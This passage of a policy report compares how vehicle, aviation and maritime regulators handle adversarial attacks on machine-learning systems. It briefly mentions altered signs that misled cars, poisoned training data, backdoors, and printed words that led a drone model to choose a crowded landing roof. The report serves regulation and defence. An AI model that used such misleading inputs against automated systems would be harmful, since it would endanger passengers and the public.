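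A separate federal supply-chain rule, issued by the Commerce Department, bans connected-car and automated driving software with certain links to China or Russia from model year 2027. The rule could keep out some deliberate backdoors, but it does not involve testing the permitted software for them.

### Approval in advance in the EU, the UK and China

In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before sale, and the approval is valid in every member state. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. As with airport scanners, the AI Act requires the European Commission to consider its requirements for high-risk AI systems when writing further vehicle rules, but does not impose those requirements directly on manufacturers.

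The UK plans for authorities to assess automated vehicles against Regulation No. 185, and the assessment will cover the manufacturer's safety management system and safety case. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers will also decide whether a vehicle may legally drive itself. The act requires safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The government has planned to put the whole system in place in the second half of 2027.

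TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, a set of recommendations for the UK, proposes that authorities audit manufacturers before approval and periodically afterwards. Each operator would also write a deployment safety case for its own service, which could address local threats that a manufacturer might not know about. For example, an operator in a city where people often put cones on robotaxis could show that it has enough staff to remove them quickly.

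China also requires approval before sale, and since January 2026 it has applied a mandatory cybersecurity standard to new types of vehicle. In December 2025 it approved its first two cars that can drive themselves in limited conditions with a driver ready to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Chinese representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that China's corresponding regulation would build on the draft global one and add more detailed provisions. More detail could make the rules easier to enforce, but it could also encourage manufacturers to prepare only for the listed cases.

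### Which approach copes better with attacks?

Advance approval lets an authority require adversarial tests before any passenger is at risk. Under self-certification, the public depends more on the manufacturer's diligence. Tesla, for example, announced no plans to fix the older cars that misread speed limit signs McAfee had altered.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that review before launch would delay technology that improves safety. It also says no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the UN draft expects. The second objection is especially serious for adversarial attacks, because an assessor has to judge whether the manufacturer's testers searched hard enough for them. An authority without that expertise could approve a weak safety case and give the public false confidence.

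Prior approval could also slow down repairs. Airports have to wait for a laboratory evaluation, but Regulation No. 155 can allow faster repairs to vehicles. A manufacturer that changes a vehicle's cybersecurity must notify the authority, which can accept the change under the existing approval or ask for further checks. The authority could therefore let the manufacturer correct a published weakness quickly and demand more evidence afterwards.

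The alliance fears that opponents in lawsuits, particularly in the United States, could obtain safety cases and use the manufacturer's own analysis against it. A company might therefore avoid recording that its engineers are still worried about a certain altered sign. Some legal protection could encourage honest records, but full secrecy would hide known weaknesses from the people they injured. Giving the regulator the complete safety case and publishing a shorter version would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

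### The UN's work on AI

A UN working group is preparing a separate reference document on AI in vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the April draft, which covers neural networks and similar systems trained by machine learning for uses such as perception, planning, control and end-to-end driving. The draft groups the risks by stage: specification, model design and training, data management, testing, and monitoring in use.

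Adversarial attacks would fit within those stages, with poisoned images under data management, searches for misleading patterns under testing, and newly published attacks under monitoring. The group plans to submit the document to the forum's June 2027 session, and small teams were still redrafting parts of it in autumn 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A reference document does not bind manufacturers, but regulators could draw on it when they amend the rules.

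GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposed second phase of work on both automated driving regulations, with at least two rounds of amendments and final drafts due by January 2029. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA calls the present rules a beginning and says regulators should revise them as evidence accumulates. Ordinary driving will provide that evidence for accidents, but regulators will also have to ask for adversarial tests to get evidence about attacks.

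### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They cover machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The agency planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

In a 2024 concept paper, EASA had already asked companies seeking approval of machine-learning systems to identify security risks that could affect safety, including AI-specific ones such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. This is clearer than the rules for cars, because companies have to consider misleading inputs even if nobody breaks into a computer.

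Security standards for conventional aircraft have a scope much like that of Regulation No. 155. They cover unauthorised electronic interference, including forged data, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming. They would cover a false position sent to a navigation system, but probably not a misleading board on a roof.

EASA's proposed AI rules may not fill this gap for every drone. In Burbano and colleagues' experiments, printed words caused a model to choose a crowded roof for an emergency landing. If a pilot approved the model's choice, the system would resemble the human-assisting AI that the proposal covers. A drone that chose a site and landed without human involvement would be more autonomous than the proposal covers, even though it would have no pilot to notice the crowd.

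### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. Under a timetable agreed in 2025, its safety committee was to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and gather experience with it. A mandatory code would follow by July 2030 and take effect on 1 January 2032. The code sets goals for ships instead of prescribing equipment, so designers will need to provide evidence much like that in a vehicle's safety case.

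Shipping already has some cybersecurity rules. Since 2021, the IMO has asked national authorities to ensure that companies address cyber risks in their safety management systems. The main classification societies, which certify how ships are built, apply common cyber requirements to ships ordered since July 2024. These measures help protect a ship's computers, but an attacker can feed a false position to its satellite navigation receiver without breaking into those computers.

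As a further safeguard, the international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight and hearing and by all other available means. Regulators still have to decide how cameras, microphones and remote staff can satisfy a rule written for human sailors. Whatever they decide, a ship that relied only on satellite positions and other vessels' broadcasts would not comply. Interference near the Strait of Hormuz has corrupted both sources at the same time.
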